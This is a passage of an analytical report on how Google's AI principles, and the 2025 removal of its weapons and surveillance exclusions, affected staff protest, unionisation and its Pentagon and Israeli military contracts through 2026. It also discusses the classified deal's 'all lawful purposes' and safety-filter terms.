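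Two DeepMind researchers followed in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for military and classified deployment, and that the company seemed unable to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She also says in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that racing to deploy general-purpose AI in today's society will be harmful overall, so restoring the 2018 list would have met only some of her objections.

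Dean left in August to launch a start-up with colleagues. Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon agreement. Dean's team cited the fun and freedom of a start-up as the reason.

### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Google's Maven contract, around a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 at most about a thousand signed, fewer are known to have resigned over the deal, and Google kept the agreement. The removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges cannot be the main reason for the difference, because Google wrote those pledges only after employees had defeated Maven.

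Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Fortune other reasons. She said that layoffs have weakened employees' position and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. She also said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and had shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one.

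Fear may also have kept some people quiet. Liguori told the BBC that staff were afraid of retaliation, though Google says it has strict policies against retaliation. DeepMind's employment contract also barred researchers for life from criticising the company. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company began looking at amending the clause after Liguori published her contract.

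The decision was also harder to influence. In 2018 Google only needed to decline to renew an existing contract. In 2026 staff were trying to stop a new agreement that rivals had accepted, after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. These outside pressures may well have mattered more than the decline in staff organisation, but the available accounts don't make it possible to separate the two.

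Some DeepMind staff in London are trying to regain influence through a union. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, hoping to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of their technology, according to The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026). The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% voted to seek recognition, but only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the union took part.

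Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, for a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

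Steinhorn, who spoke to Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and put staff numbers at 1,200. Her sources think they have more leverage than most technology workers because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company has avoided layoffs for years. They want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armies automate killing. They say management's legal position is that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. If that is correct, staff could win the ballot and still have no formal say over military contracts.

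## What the change meant for Google's military contracts

Google signed large contracts with the Pentagon and the Israeli government while the exclusion list was in force. The record before 2025 therefore only partly supports the assumption, shared by both sides of the argument, that the list affected which contracts Google took.

### Contracts under the exclusion list

In October 2018, four months after publishing its AI Principles, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion to build a single cloud for the Pentagon. It said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required and could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. The principles probably contributed to the decision, but Google might not have won the contract anyway.

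The weapons pledge did not clearly forbid JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. A defence department's cloud runs payroll and email as well as any weapons-related systems, so causing injury is hardly its principal purpose. Google said its concern was that it had no assurance about how the Pentagon would use the service.

By December 2022 that worry mattered less. Google took a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which replaced JEDI and was worth $9 billion, shared among its suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's exclusion list was the same as in 2018, and the new contract left the company with much the same uncertainty. One difference is that the Pentagon awards this work task by task, so a supplier can choose which tasks to bid for.

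Fortune (2026) reports that the 2018 backlash made Google wary of any project for the US defence industry. Google was more cautious than its pledges required, and this caution faded while the pledges were still in force. Fear of another staff revolt probably restrained Google at least as much as the pledges did.

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to supply cloud services to Israel's government. Google has said its work for that government was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). The Post had earlier reported that Google employees rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One employee warned that Israel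 might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve its requests. These reports make Google's description hard to accept in full, but they don't show that Google broke the exclusion list, which never ruled out military customers.

### The whistleblower's allegation

In August 2025, a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, alleging that Google broke its principles in 2024 by helping an Israeli military contractor.

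According to internal documents that The Washington Post reviewed, Google's cloud division received a support request in July 2024 from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender had the same name as an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The sender wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google staff suggested fixes and ran internal tests, and after several messages the sender reported that the problem had gone away by itself.

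Google denies breaking its principles. A spokesperson said staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which Google said was too little for any meaningful use.

That answer is about how much AI the customer used, but the exclusion list set no minimum. The reporters also noted that Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would buy about 22 hours of footage on top of nearly 17 free hours. That would be very little for an army at war but plenty for a trial, though it is unclear whether the account used this service.

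The allegation has weaknesses too. It is doubtful that answering a support question counts as designing or deploying a weapon, and the complaint cites no specific evidence that the footage related to operations in Gaza. Software that finds soldiers in aerial video raises the same difficulty as Project Maven, because a person may decide whether to attack after the software labels them.

The complainant said many of their own projects had gone through Google's ethics review, which they called "robust", but that the company did not apply the same standard to Israel and Gaza. If that is right, the principles limited ordinary projects but not work for an important customer.

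The complaint also shows one way a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. According to the complaint, Google misled investors because it had repeated its AI policies in federal filings. Such a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation, and the regulator declined to comment. Since February 2025, Google has no longer promised to avoid weapons work, so a similar complaint about new work of that kind would be much harder to bring.

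### The 2025 prototype agreement and GenAI.mil

Five months after Google rewrote its principles, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is a poor guide to what Google would earn. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to Google at signing, for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains", with completion due in July 2026, according to the copy of the award notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

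In Google's announcement, Kelly (2025), a vice-president in its public-sector business, presented the award as a continuation of long-standing work with the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The documents show that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decisions.

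Besides delivering software, all four agreements provided for two-way information sharing. The companies were also to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks from upcoming AI models, according to a passage of the article that the AI Now Institute reproduces. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objects that this is a conflict of interest, since the companies would be judging the dangers of their own products.

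The exclusion list probably would not have kept Google out of this agreement, since Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement with the Pentagon in 2025 while its terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The list might have kept Google from building particular prototypes, but the public records are heavily redacted and don't show which ones it built.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified AI platform for its staff, with Gemini as the first model. Daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google's early lead lasted until 31 August, when the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

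An office assistant for military staff is well within the work Pichai said in 2018 that Google would still do, but the terms may matter more than the product. In a February 2026 message to colleagues, which he reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner cited press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and removed some restrictions from the model. If those reports were accurate, Google had accepted the central term of the classified agreement at least two months before signing it.

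### The April 2026 agreement

Google signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg. Most of what the public knows about its terms comes from a single source who spoke to the technology publication The Information. Reuters relayed the terms in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried, but could not verify them:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
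- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Both parties agree that, unless humans have "appropriate" oversight and control, the system is "not intended for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons (choosing targets included) and "should not be used for" either.
- The agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

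Another source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Critics consider the sentence on surveillance and weapons non-binding, mainly because it uses the word "should". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, points out in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not" and creates no obligation that Google could enforce. The phrase "not intended for" is also non-binding because it describes a purpose without forbidding anything. Even with firmer verbs, someone would have to decide what oversight is "appropriate", and Google has no right to overrule the government's decision.

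The clause about filters may matter more than the verbs. Filters are technical safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests. If Gemini refused to help choose a target, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the settings. Bullock thinks Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful purpose, and he notes that mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. OpenAI, by contrast, had claimed that its technical safeguards would stop the Pentagon from crossing the company's red lines.

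The sentence has some value because it records what both parties say they want. Google could cite it in a dispute, but would first have to learn of a misuse. Google describes the arrangement as "API access", which normally allows a supplier to scan a customer's requests. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's closed network, with no connection back to the company. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google mentions access "including on Google infrastructure" but does not make clear who can see the requests.

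Binding terms alone would not solve this problem, because a supplier that cannot observe how its system is used has to rely on the customer's honesty. Anthropic had firmer restrictions than Google, but Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, the company's Claude model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

On 1 May the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put AI on classified networks. The Office of Senator Warren's July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) quotes the department's plan to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments" on these networks. That plan goes further than translation and fleet maintenance, the examples Google's spokesperson had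 given.

Very little more about the agreement has become public since then. The Intercept has obtained OpenAI's classified contract but in September was still waiting for Google's. In late October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* still relied on the May announcement to describe the work. There seems to have been no public news of another Google contract with the Pentagon by early December 2026.

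### The drone-swarm contest

The best evidence that the benefit-risk test still restrains Google is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for controlling drone swarms by voice. According to Bloomberg's account, which UAS Vision reposted as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, the software would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for the drones. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for control from "launch to termination".

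Google submitted one of the successful proposals. A few weeks later, on 11 February 2026, it told the government it was leaving. Internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review, but the official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review.

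The records make it quite likely that Google refused on ethical grounds, but they don't prove it, because the decision could have followed the review and still had another cause. Some of the staff involved were disappointed to leave, which suggests that the team had enough people and interest to continue. If the review led to the decision, Google refused a weapons project a year after deleting its weapons pledge, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their terms.

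But Google also entered the contest. The 2018 list would have given a team a strong reason not to apply, so the rewrite may have made the bid possible even though it did not determine the result. Outsiders did not learn of the refusal for more than two months, and then only from a leak. Google gave a reason other than its new principles, and so passed up the chance to show that they could stop a project.

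Anthropic's conduct complicates the case for fixed exclusions. It had published red lines on autonomous weapons, but it applied to the same contest after concluding that its proposal did not cross them. The Pentagon did not select it. Google withdrew, even though it had deleted its own limits. How narrowly a company interprets an exclusion can therefore matter as much as whether it has one.

### Both versions applied to two uses

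Under the 2018 weapons entry, a reviewer of the drone contest would have to decide whether the technology's "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. The Pentagon wanted the software, which turns "left" into an instruction, for drone swarms that would share information about targets, as part of a system covering the mission from launch to termination. The same software could steer drones on a rescue mission, but in the Pentagon's implementation it directly facilitates attacks. The entry therefore rules the project out without requiring the reviewer to estimate its benefits.

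Under the 2025 text, the reviewer has to make that estimate. A swarm might keep soldiers out of danger or deter an invasion. It might also act on a misheard command, or give one person more drones than they can properly supervise. The text calls for "appropriate human oversight", but a commander speaking to the swarm arguably provides some. Two conscientious reviewers could both read the text correctly and reach opposite decisions.

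A general model on a classified network is much harder to judge by the 2018 weapons entry. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and its main implementation on the network may not be either, if most users are summarising reports or planning supplies. If an officer connected Gemini to a Pentagon-built system that proposes targets, that system would probably fall under the entry, but Google could say that it had neither designed nor deployed a weapon. The entry could therefore cover that use of the model without covering its sale.

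The old list could still have affected the terms of such a sale. A company that has publicly promised not to deploy AI for weapons has a reason to demand a contract that lets it keep the promise, as Anthropic did. Google would have found it awkward to keep its pledge on its website while giving up any veto and agreeing to adjust its filters. It would have had to insist on firmer terms, defend a very narrow reading of the pledge, or delete the pledge at that point.

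The 2025 text creates less of a conflict, but Turner's objection applies to it because Google does not know the uses it is supposed to weigh. Part of the risk estimate depends on filters that the government can change. Even if the estimate for the whole contract is favourable, the contract could easily include individual uses that would fail the test badly.

The change therefore mattered most for purpose-built weapons, such as the swarm system that Google abandoned. It affected the classified agreement, which critics object to most, less directly, influencing the contract's terms more than Google's ability to sell to the Pentagon.

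### Pressure from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's demands probably explain those terms better than the rewrite does. On 9 January 2026 it gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" language, according to Turner. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts Anthropic's refusal. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared its models a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days. OpenAI had announced its own classified agreement on 27 February.

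By the time Google signed, it had seen one competitor punished for refusing and others rewarded for accepting. The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, called reliance on one model a mistake, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, including everything on Maven, which Palantir now runs. The Pentagon thus replaced its main supplier in about six months, which supports Hassabis's view that one company's refusal prevents little.

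The courts have not fully settled whether the government may exclude a supplier this way. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. A lower court's August ruling against the government in a parallel case remained in effect. Google had already signed in April, but the appeals decision makes it riskier for the company to demand binding limits now.

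This pressure came too late to explain the rewrite, and it doesn't fully explain why Google accepted terms that Axios described as more permissive than OpenAI's. Woo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that Google had proposed additional contract language during the negotiations to prevent some uses of its AI. The "should not" sentence may be what remained of that proposal.

One possible reason for the weaker terms is that the Pentagon trusted Google less. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. Some feared it might "bow out again" even if it agreed to broad use of its AI. These officials would have wanted a clause denying Google any veto, though there is no public evidence that this is why the agreement has one. Deleting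 the exclusion list more than a year earlier had not been enough to convince them that Google was a dependable supplier.
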